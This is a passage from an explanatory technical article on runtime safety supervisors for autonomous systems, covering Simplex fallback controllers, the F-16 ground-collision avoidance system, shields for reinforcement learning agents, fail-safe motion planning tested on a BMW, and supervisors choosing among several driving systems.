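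As the robot travels, the decision module estimates which bends the robot could meet during a recovery. It keeps only the states that belong to the regions for all of those bends. On a gentle left-hand curve, it can ignore the regions for sharp right turns, so the robot has more room.

The advanced controller may continue as long as at least one certified controller could recover the robot from the predicted next state. If none could, the certified controller that passed the previous check takes over. As the robot gets closer to its path, a faster certified controller may replace that one. The advanced controller resumes once the robot is inside a small contour of the kind described above.

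Jäger and colleagues used two certified controllers, one set for 1 metre per second with a large safe region and one set for 1.5 metres per second with a smaller region. They injected faults that reversed the steering. In 1,000 runs with both controllers, simulated with the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.97 metres from the path. The advanced controller kept control until the robot was, on average, 0.44 metres off the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one certified controller was available.

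A lookahead of one control period (0.05 seconds) was enough in simulation, but the real robot needed a much longer one. The table combines the circular-path tests in which both certified controllers were available.

| How far ahead the module looked | Takeovers | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 12 | 8 | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 16 | 9 | 2.0 m |
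| 0.5 seconds | 43 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 24 | 0 | 0.6 m |

The equations behind the proof left out wheel slip and delays in the motors, so the certified regions didn't describe what the real robot could do. Looking further ahead compensated for this, but the researchers found the right distance by experiment, and the proof doesn't cover it. The 24 takeovers without a violation show only that fewer than about one in eight takeovers would fail, by the 3/n rule.

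Adding the second certified controller also caused failures when the module looked half a second ahead. Each controller alone kept the robot within the limit in every test, but the pair failed three times, each time when the module switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. Every additional controller adds handovers that depend on the model being right.

In a final test, the decision module supervised a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. The module looked 0.6 seconds ahead, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path on all three runs. The certified controller took over from the network about once per run, for about a second at most. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, out of the 50 available in each period. The method is therefore fast enough for a small robot, but three runs are too few to establish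 that it is reliable.

### Letting the monitor use learned perception

A safe region is useful only if the supervisor can locate the obstacles. Bansal and colleagues build on Perception Simplex, which divides obstacle detection between a learned system and a simpler one in the same way. The learned system finds obstacles and drives. The simpler detector, based on lidar and geometry, is proven to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. The proof gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

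The simple detector can't recognise lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle beside the road. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned system. The safety layer can report an obstacle that the learned system missed and request a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. The safety layer also uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

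Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer can use such unverified information without weakening the original guarantee, as long as the information is independent of the function the layer protects. Lane detection qualifies because it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on its result. A processing step that feeds into obstacle detection does not qualify, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the learned system and its monitor.

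The researchers tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. In each run, they made the learned system miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed every time, while the cars protected by Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex always stopped. When it was in the neighbouring lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one of the ten runs. Synergistic Simplex finished in seven, taking about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected car.

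The learned driving system in that simulator couldn't accept instructions to avoid an obstacle, so the researchers tested the request for a new plan separately, using different driving software with which the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet shown both links working together in one car.

The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the safety layer may place an obstacle straight ahead in another lane. Suppose a lane fault causes this error half the time and causes an accident through the planner 20% of the time, while a missed obstacle causes an accident 90% of the time if nothing stops the car. When both kinds of detection fail, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give an accident probability of 92% without protection, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

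How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The definition of independence requires only that neither function feeds into the other, so both may still use the same camera and early stages of a neural network. In the simulator test, both outputs came from a single learned model. Given Knight and Leveson's experiment, assuming that the two functions' faults are unrelated would be unwise, and designers should measure how often the faults coincide before relying on the lane information. The proof also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles don't move, although the researchers note that it still applies to vehicles moving away from the car.

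### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has used the Simplex idea in military service since autumn 2014. The pilot acts as the advanced controller, and the baseline controller performs a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g.

The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery begins when the predicted path touches a safety buffer around the terrain. It ends as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, and control then returns to the pilot.

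As a rough example, a jet diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height every second. If rolling level takes one second and the pull-up needs another 470 metres, the system must start the recovery no lower than about 650 metres above the ground, plus the buffer. Because this height depends on the dive angle, an alarm set at a fixed altitude would sound too late in a steeper dive and needlessly early in a shallow one.

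Many of the system's requirements prohibit it from starting a recovery in certain conditions, such as during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or switch the system off. For low flying, they can also choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection but causes fewer unwanted recoveries.

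In the May 2016 incident, the instructor told the student over the radio three times to recover. The automatic recovery began at about the third call, when the student was unconscious and couldn't have responded to any warning. This is clear evidence that the design works outside a simulator, although one case can't establish a success rate.

Hobbs and colleagues also report that knowing the system was 98% reliable increased test pilots' trust in it. That figure is much better for a backup that acts only when the pilot has already failed than for a system flying the aircraft on its own, where it would be far too low. If the figure means that two in a hundred necessary recoveries fail, the system would still stop nearly all the crashes it was designed to prevent.

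A single manoeuvre is easy to verify and matches how pilots would react, which helped them accept it. Some situations need more choices, so a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, and versions of ground avoidance for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more. These systems commonly wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then begin it just before it is too late. This delays the intervention as long as possible, much as a second certified controller does for the delivery robot.

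### When two recoveries conflict

An aircraft may need protection from the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace at the same time. For such cases, the ASTM standard F3269 allows one switch to select among several recovery functions. But an approved recovery for each danger doesn't determine what the aircraft should do when two dangers coincide, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to design such systems as an open research question.

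Suppose a jet is flying low towards a hill, and another aircraft is approaching slightly above it. The ground monitor requires a climb, and the traffic monitor requires a descent. Each monitor can correctly classify the jet's state as recoverable, because some manoeuvre avoids the danger it monitors, but there may be no manoeuvre that avoids both. The designers therefore have to show that a single course of action avoids both dangers, not just that the state belongs to both safe regions.

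The delivery robot doesn't have this problem when it combines regions for different bends, because those regions all belong to the same controller.

One solution is to combine the monitors. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System handles ground and air collisions together. When another aircraft approaches at low altitude, the system considers only avoidance manoeuvres that also clear the ground. In the example, it might choose a climbing left turn, even though neither separate monitor would have picked that first. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this approach gives better results but greatly increases cost and development time.

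The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the monitors and recoveries separate so that engineers can verify, replace or add them one at a time. If two monitors trigger at once, the switch handles the most critical danger first and then the next, as a human pilot would. This ordering makes the switch harder to verify, and the aircraft may break the less important rule. For example, it might pull up to avoid the ground and enter forbidden airspace before it can turn away.

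Ranking the dangers works well when one violation is much less serious than the other. Crossing an airspace boundary for a few seconds is usually better than hitting the ground. Ranking doesn't help with the hill and the approaching aircraft, because a collision with either is fatal. For pairs like that, an integrated design is probably worth the extra effort.

Some monitors block a recovery instead of triggering one. A failure monitor does this when the recovery would rely on faulty or outdated sensor data, and an interlock monitor does it when the recovery would cause damage, such as a sudden movement while two robots are connected. The F-16 system gives these monitors priority because its first requirement is to do no harm. This is sensible when an alert pilot is flying, but if the pilot is unconscious, a false failure report removes the only remaining protection.

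Recoveries can also depend on each other. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover that visits a list of targets and must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the planning component falls back to a plan to return to the last charging station. This is safe only if the navigation component gets the rover there without using more energy than it spent on the way out. The certified navigation controller guarantees this but the advanced one doesn't, so navigation has to fall back whenever planning does, even if navigation's own monitor has found nothing wrong.

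A central decision module could analyse every combination of advanced and baseline controllers, but the number of combinations doubles with each component, reaching 1,024 with ten. Phan and colleagues instead give each component a contract that states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Engineers can then prove the components safe one at a time, and the contracts show which ones have to switch together. The SOTER paper leaves this coordination to future work, so a team using SOTER for the rover would have to add it.

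## Guaranteeing that a safe action always remains

When two recoveries conflict, or when both programs in the lane-change supervisor make unsafe suggestions, the supervisor can permit only an emergency action. Designers can try to prevent this by keeping the machine out of situations that have no safe way out. A shield does this with a precomputed list of situations from which a safe course of action exists. Other designs keep a verified escape manoeuvre ready at all times and let the machine adopt a new plan only if it comes with a new escape manoeuvre.

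### Shields for programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most. This is dangerous outside a simulator, because the agent doesn't learn to avoid walls until it has hit one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a shield between the agent and its surroundings during and after training.

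The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In the second case, the agent can also submit a ranking, such as "left, then straight on, then brake", and the shield carries out the highest-ranked action that is safe. If every action in the ranking is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action that the agent didn't list. The lane-change supervisor can't do this, because it considers only what the variants suggest.

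Designers have to decide what the agent should learn from a rejected choice. Suppose the agent tries to drive into a wall and the shield turns the car instead. If the agent receives the reward for the turn, it may keep choosing the wall forever, because the shield always converts that choice into a good result. If it receives a penalty, it will probably choose the wall less often, but it isn't guaranteed to stop. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

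### Deleting the states with no way out

To compute a shield, engineers treat the machine's operation as a game. The machine chooses its actions, and an imagined opponent chooses everything else, within the limits of a model of the surroundings. The procedure is as follows:

1. List every state in which the machine is not currently breaking a safety rule.
2. Delete each state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list, whatever the opponent does.
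3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The toy car controller described earlier came from the same kind of deletion, but without an opponent.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 with it closed. To limit wear, the controller must leave the valve alone for three seconds after each switch. The agent's task is to save heating energy, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

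The deletion is short enough to do by hand if the level is a whole number from 1 to 99. A state consists of the level, the valve's position, and how many more seconds the valve must stay there.

| Valve | Levels deleted in pass 1 | Levels deleted in pass 2 | Levels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, must stay open 2 more seconds | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | 1 to 95 |
| Open, must stay open 1 more second | 98, 99 | none | 1 to 97 |
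| Open, free to close | none | none | 1 to 99 |
| Closed, must stay closed 2 more seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed, must stay closed 1 more second | 1 | none | 2 to 99 |
| Closed, free to open | none | none | 1 to 99 |

At 98 litres with a valve that must stay open, the level could reach 100 within a second, so the first pass deletes that state. At 96 litres with two seconds to go, the level could reach 98 with one second to go. The first pass deleted that state, so the second pass deletes the 96-litre state too. A third pass deletes nothing.

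The shield's rules follow from the table. If the controller opens the valve, the level may rise by 2 litres in the first second, and the valve must then stay open for two more. The maximum level in that state is 95 litres, so the shield allows opening only at 93 litres or below. Closing the valve may lower the level by 1 litre and leads to a state with a minimum of 3 litres, so the shield allows closing only at 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits, which a computer found in less than a second by solving a game with 602 states.

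Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, because the last pass would have deleted any state without one. That action leads to another remaining state, which also has an allowed action, and so on indefinitely. For example, at 99 litres with the valve open and free to close, the only allowed action is to close it, and the level can then only stay the same or fall. If the procedure deletes the machine's starting state, the designers learn before operation that no controller could guarantee safety under their model.

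The shield excludes an action only if the opponent could then force a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that any shield that allowed more actions would be unsafe in some environment that fits the model. The shield may still be too strict for a particular tank. If the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but the shield excludes it because the model allows for an inflow of 2 litres per second.

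In their experiments, shields never made learning worse and usually sped it up. A simulated car that had to circle a block without hitting the walls learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe ones found the best route. Ranking helps because the agent can learn about several actions in one step without suffering the consequences of the unsafe ones. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing the score. All of these experiments were simulations, and for the grid worlds the researchers gave the shield an exact model.

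### When every action carries some risk

An ordinary shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as a certainty, so if other road users move partly at random, deleting unsafe states may leave none. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one available.

For each action, a computer works out the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve afterwards if it made the best possible choices. Let r be this risk for a given action and r* the risk of the safest action. The shield allows the action if

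δ × r ≤ r*,

where the designers choose δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

| Risks of three available actions | Highest risk allowed | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0.1%, 4% | 0% | the first |
| 1%, 1.5%, 4% | 2% | the first two |
| 60%, 70%, 95% | 120% | all three |

The safest action always passes, because δ × r* can't exceed r*. A fixed limit of, say, 1% would exclude all three actions in the last row and leave the agent with no permitted action.

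The last row also shows that when the situation is already dangerous, the rule allows almost any action, including one that is nearly certain to end badly. Jansen and colleagues let designers change δ during operation, so a shield could allow only the safest action whenever r* is high.

They tested the method on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The shield used a model of the ghosts that a program had learned by watching them in small mazes. The table gives the share of games won during 300 rounds of training.

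| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned model build up over longer periods. Three or four ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, and by the time the danger is within the shield's range, every move may be bad. The player still lost, even though the shield always left at least one action available. In a second test, with a forklift in a simulated warehouse, the success rate rose from 16% to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

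Limiting the risk of each choice doesn't limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this with a three-step example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the usual models of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes.) In each of the first two steps, the agent can take a harmless action or one that fails 10% of the time. The last step fails 10% of the time whatever the agent does. At the first step, the risky action raises the lowest achievable total risk from 10% to 19%. This is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. At the second step, the shield compares the same two figures and allows the risky action again. An agent that takes both risky actions fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time.

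A shield that guaranteed a limit on the total risk would have to block some agents that respect the limit. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rooms a robot enters, and each room has a button that wrecks the robot. The owner accepts a 50% chance of a wreck. A robot that would press the button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would press it in both is not. When the robot is in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. If the shield allows both buttons, the risk can reach 100%, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a robot that would press only that button and so was within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that this conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0% and 100%.

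They decide in advance where the agent may take risks. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds riskier choices one at a time. These can come, for example, from a log of the agent's past behaviour. The shield keeps each choice only if the worst agent it would then allow still meets the limit. The safest actions remain available wherever the shield blocks a choice.

In a simulated drone delivery with a risk limit of 20%, a reckless agent failed 24% of the time without a shield. An ordinary shield eliminated failures but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A shield built from logs allowed 66% and kept the failure rate at the 20% limit. A version built during operation allowed 54%, with a failure rate of 16%.

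The version built during operation may add choices only between runs. In the two-room example, a shield that updated itself mid-run could add the left button whenever the robot entered the left room and the right button whenever it entered the right one. Each updated shield would meet the limit on its own, but the robot could press the button every time it entered a room.

### Keeping an escape manoeuvre in store

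Real traffic has too many possible states to list them all and delete the unsafe ones in advance, so in Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, the car maintains an emergency manoeuvre that would stop it without a collision. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* develops this into a safety check that works with any driving program and takes less than 40 milliseconds.

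The driving program plans for what other road users will most likely do. The checker computes all the space each of them could reach by moving legally. It then finds the last moment in the plan from which the car can still avoid all of that space, and attaches an escape manoeuvre that starts there. For example, if a car in the next lane could legally cut in, the checker might approve two seconds of the intended plan followed by braking. The braking is usually not needed, because the checker approves a new plan before the two seconds are over.

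The escape manoeuvre covers only a few seconds, so it must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as stopped in a suitable place or following another vehicle at a sufficient distance. Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour). With the settings Pek and Althoff used, the car behind reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the one in front may brake at 5. The car behind needs 28.3 metres to stop and the one in front needs 19.3, so the gap must be at least 9 metres.

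The car would need the full 28.3 metres to brake behind a stationary obstacle. But it could swerve fully into the next lane in about 1.2 seconds, covering only 17.2 metres. If the next lane is certain to be clear, the checker can therefore let the car continue about 11 metres further before it has to swerve.

The proof that the car always has a safe plan works by induction:

1. The car starts at a standstill, and staying there is its first escape manoeuvre.
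2. At any later time, assume that the car is following an approved plan that ends with an escape manoeuvre. The driving program now proposes a new plan.
3. If the checker can attach a new escape manoeuvre to the proposal, the car adopts the combined plan.
4. If it can't, the car keeps following the old plan, including the old escape manoeuvre if the time for it comes.
5. In both cases the car is again following an approved plan, so the argument repeats from step 2.

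Black-Box Simplex relies on the same argument. The driving program resumes control as soon as the checker approves one of its proposals, even if the escape manoeuvre hasn't finished.

The proof covers only collisions that the car itself would cause. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

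### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the driving program with a deliberately bad one that weaved from side to side and aimed for random speeds. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the escape manoeuvre stopped it just short of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in about 45 metres ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian.

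These tests show that a real car can carry out the computed manoeuvres. They are weaker evidence about traffic, because the other road users were dummies or simulations. Even if the 127 tests were independent samples of real emergencies, the 3/n rule would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.4%.

To find out how often the checker would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four commuter drives on a 17-kilometre route near Munich with a person at the wheel. They later ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's actions as the proposed plan. In the drive with the most interventions, it approved 6,056 of 6,157 situations and rejected 101. Pek and Althoff examined each rejection:

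| Reason for the rejection | Share of all rejections | Judged justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing right-of-way rules in the model | about 33% | no |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | about 26% | yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | about 18% | yes |
| Software failed to compute an escape manoeuvre | about 14% | no |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | about 7% | no |
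| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | about 3% | yes |

Counting the uncertain cases as justified may understate the number of unjustified rejections, because some of those plans may have been harmless. But most of the unjustified rejections have causes that engineers can fix, such as the missing right-of-way rules. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

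In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, TUM's press release on the 2020 paper, Althoff says that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The commuter recordings suggest a small loss, at least until the model includes right of way. Passengers may accept this loss. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports user studies of an adaptive cruise control system in which the safety layer made people feel significantly safer and more comfortable.

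### Combining a shield with an escape manoeuvre

A shield can also use an escape manoeuvre as its last option. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff did this in 2020 with an agent that learned when to change lanes on a motorway. Before each choice, a safety layer compared the possible manoeuvres with all the space other vehicles might occupy, and hid the unsafe ones from the agent. This technique, called action masking, corresponds to the shield that provides a list of safe actions. If no manoeuvre was left, a verified fail-safe controller took over. The researchers trained and tested the agent on recorded motorway traffic and reported that it caused no collisions in either phase.

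The mask alone couldn't have guaranteed this, because it covered only a few standard manoeuvres, and all of them can be unsafe at once even if the car could still avoid a collision by braking in some other way. The fail-safe controller handles those cases. This guarantee, too, covers only collisions that the agent causes, because recorded vehicles don't react to the agent and may drive into it from behind.

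*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies a similar check to driving software made up of several behaviour components. Each component must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one, and a verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against the worst that other road users might do.

The company IVEX checks its safety rules for conflicts before the car drives. *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* (Dinh, Romano and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one rule requires a change to the left lane while another requires a change to the right. A solver looks for situations in which the rules permit no action, so that engineers can correct the rules. Even if the rules always permit some action, the driving program may not propose one, so IVEX's design also includes a library of emergency manoeuvres for when no proposal is safe enough. The published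 tests measure computing time, which stayed below 40 milliseconds for a five-second trajectory among 30 vehicles, but not how well the emergency manoeuvres work.

### What the guarantees depend on

The guarantee depends on a correct model. If water can enter the tank at 2.5 litres per second instead of the modelled 2, opening the valve at 93 litres may add 7.5 litres before the controller can close it, overflowing the tank even though the shield followed its rules.

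In the construction that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the shield allows every action once it detects that its model is wrong. They count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the machine, since no controller can be responsible for surroundings that break the assumptions, and after that the machine can't lose the game. This makes sense in the proof but would be dangerous in operation. A practical shield should instead treat an observation that its model rules out as an alarm and switch to a cautious fallback.

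For probabilistic shields, small errors add up: a missed 1% chance of failure per step becomes 63% over a hundred steps.

Researchers have responded with robust shields, which must hold for a range of possible models, and adaptive shields, which change as data come in. Recent examples include *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Heck and colleagues describe other methods that learn the model while the agent trains, or that block actions leading too close to states the learned model classifies as unsafe. They note that these methods can be provably safe only if the learned model is also guaranteed to be accurate.

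The 3/n rule indicates how conservative a learned model has to be. If an action has never failed in 100 trials, its failure rate could still be 3%, and a robust shield would have to use about that rate. More trials would lower it, but a shield that excludes the action also prevents the agent from running them. The data then have to come from simulation, a supervised test or another machine.

**Limits on what others do.** The checker in the BMW assumes that other road users obey the law, although its predictions can adjust to a road user who has already broken a rule. If designers dropped this assumption entirely, the checker would reject nearly every plan on a two-lane road, because any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line. Even a standing car wouldn't be safe, so the induction would fail at its first step. Designers therefore have to choose which violations to include. Pedestrians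 who cross in the wrong place are common enough to plan for, but drivers who deliberately ram other cars probably aren't.

The checker also assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into the sensors' range.

A shield can guarantee safety only from the states that remain after the deletion. If someone opens the tank's valve by hand at 97 litres, the shield can't rule out an overflow. The drivers on the Munich route sometimes followed other cars so closely that no escape manoeuvre existed. A car should therefore take over from a human driver only after finding a first escape manoeuvre.

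### Safe actions that make the task impossible

An action can be safe and still make the journey impossible to complete. Suppose a delivery car has fuel for 12 kilometres. It has to visit a checkpoint 2 kilometres behind it and then reach a goal 6 kilometres ahead of its present position, which takes 10 kilometres in total. If the driving program first continues straight for 2 kilometres, nothing dangerous happens, but the car then has fuel for only 10 kilometres and needs 12 to visit the checkpoint and reach the goal.

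*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) proposes a filter that rejects such commands. The filter predicts several steps ahead and checks at each step that the car keeps safe distances and stays on the road, and that it can still visit its checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and finish within its fuel budget. If a command fails either check, a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

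They tested the filter in a driving simulator by making the route planner give faulty commands, with 108 runs for each method.

| Method | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted zone |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 44% | 31% |
| Monitor that checks the mission's current state | 44% | 29% |
| Filter that predicts safety and the mission | 73% | 15% |

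The result for Simplex was predictable because it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The current-state monitor is a fairer comparison. It detected mission problems, but often too late to save the mission. Longer predictions helped for the same reason. The new filter completed 52% of missions when it predicted one step ahead, 72% with four steps, and 73% with eight.

Tsai and Hariri also analysed the 30 runs in which the filter failed. The fallback had taken over in every run but hadn't been enough, and 24 runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. In nine, the filter had detected the mission problem late or not at all. They conclude that the main weakness is the fallback rather than the detection. This fits the design, in which the filter checks the proposed command without first verifying that the fallback would work. Pek and Althoff's checker approves a plan only after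 verifying its fallback.

The filter also rejects safe commands that would spoil the mission, just as it rejects dangerous ones. Once the mission has become impossible, every command spoils it, so the filter can exclude safe actions and leave the car with only its fallback. A better design could apply the deletion procedure twice, first to remove the states with no safe way out, and then to remove the remaining states from which the car can't finish its task. The supervisor would keep the car within the smaller set of states while it could, and switch to the larger set if the task became impossible.

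## Choosing among several complete driving systems

The fallback in Tsai and Hariri's tests could only slow the car and keep it in its lane. A second complete driving system could do more, such as change lanes or drive around an obstacle. Some designs therefore run two or more complete systems, known as channels, in parallel. Each channel builds its own world model and then plans its own trajectory. The world model describes the road, the objects on it and their likely movements.

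The supervisor checks each trajectory against every channel's world model, a cross-check that the lane-change supervisor's printed rules lack.

### Errors with no part broken

A driving system can make a dangerous mistake while every part works as designed, because its perception or planning isn't good enough for the scene. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. It differs from a fault, such as a memory error or a crashed program, which engineers have good ways to detect. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a car turning right at a T-junction. Its software detected and tracked a pedestrian but didn't predict that the pedestrian would cross, an error that a self-test would not have found. The car didn't slow down, and the driver had to take over.

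Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when a test car left automated mode) that companies reported to California for 2021. Insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. They also watched ten hours of test-drive videos of systems from nine brands and compared the road with the world model on each car's display. They found errors in 71 scenes and judged that the errors in 62 of them could have been dangerous if the driver hadn't intervened or if other road users had behaved differently. Some of the videos came from the developers, who may have picked favourable drives.

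A second copy of the same system wouldn't reveal such errors because it would make them too, as the standby unit on Ariane 501 did. A different system may disagree with the first, but the supervisor still has to select the car's action.

### How long a switch can wait

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a supervisor that delays this decision for as long as it safely can. Every 0.1 seconds in the paper's simulations, the supervisor compares every trajectory with every world model, which takes four comparisons for two channels and nine for three. For each future moment, it multiplies the probability of each possible accident by its severity and adds up the results. If this risk reaches a fixed threshold in any world model, the trajectory counts as dangerous. The threshold reflects the experimenter's own judgment of what risk is unreasonable.

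The Last Safe Intervention Time is the longest a car can follow a dangerous trajectory and still avoid the danger with an emergency action, in this case hard braking. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 57 metres ahead, the car can travel 32 metres before it must brake, so the Last Safe Intervention Time is 1.6 seconds. If no world model predicts any danger, the time is infinite.

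Another channel usually has to take over earlier than that, because passengers don't want it to brake so hard. A channel that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared needs 57 metres to stop, so it must take over with 1.6 seconds left. One that brakes at 4.5 needs 44 metres and can wait until about 1 second is left. Each channel therefore has a "consideration time", which also reflects the designers' order of preference. In the simulations, it was 1.8 seconds for the first channel, 1.5 for the second and 1.0 for the third.

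The supervisor applies three rules in order. It counts a channel as safe if its Last Safe Intervention Time is at least 1.9 seconds.

1. If a more preferred channel is safe and the last switch was at least two seconds ago, switch to it.
2. Otherwise, find the safe channels whose consideration time is at least as long as the current channel's Last Safe Intervention Time. If there are any, switch to the most preferred one.
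3. Otherwise, keep the current channel until only 0.4 seconds are left, then take the emergency action.

In one simulation, a pedestrian is about to cross the road. The first channel's world model places the pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel's places the pedestrian correctly. The first two rows of the table describe what happened. The last two continue the example, assuming that the second channel's trajectory was also dangerous.

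| Time | Time left for the first channel | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.6 s | keep the first channel, because 1.6 is more than 1.5 |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 s | switch to the second channel, which continues the journey safely |
| 0.6 s | 1.0 s | switch to a third channel, if there is one and it is safe |
| 1.2 s | 0.4 s | take the emergency action |

Waiting gives the first channel a chance to correct its plan and filters out brief false alarms. If a nonexistent pedestrian appears in the second world model when 1.8 seconds are left and disappears within 0.3 seconds, the car never changes channel. If a danger first appears with only one second left, the supervisor switches immediately.

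The design can also shorten a channel's consideration time if its trajectories have often been dangerous recently, which lowers the channel's rank. The researchers turned this feature off because their scenarios were short. The feature could lower the rank of the wrong channel. If the second channel often reports nonexistent objects, the first channel's trajectories pass through them and are counted as dangerous. The second channel plans around its own false detections, so its trajectories are not.

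### When each channel finds fault with the other

Two channels can each have a good reason to reject the other's plan. In another simulation, a pedestrian is walking in the car's lane and a vehicle is driving alongside in the next lane. The first channel fails to detect the pedestrian, so its trajectory would hit the pedestrian according to the second channel's world model. The second channel fails to detect the vehicle, so its plan to overtake the pedestrian would hit the vehicle according to the first channel's world model.

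The supervisor rejects both and brakes hard. Braking follows a path planned by one of the channels, so the supervisor chooses the path with the longer Last Safe Intervention Time. As the car slows, the other vehicle drives ahead. Overtaking is now safe in both world models, so the second channel takes over and finishes the journey.

Neither channel represented the scene correctly, but together they had all the information needed to avoid both collisions. A design with a fused world model uses this information earlier, by restricting its one main planner to space that both world models mark as free. In the same test, it passed both objects with gentler braking. However, if the main planner fails, no other planner can continue the journey.

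### Six designs in simulation

Hanselaar and colleagues compared six designs in ten kinds of test, most of them at speeds from 8 to 25 metres per second. The errors included missed objects, misplaced objects, wrong predictions, dangerous plans and "ghosts", meaning objects that don't exist.

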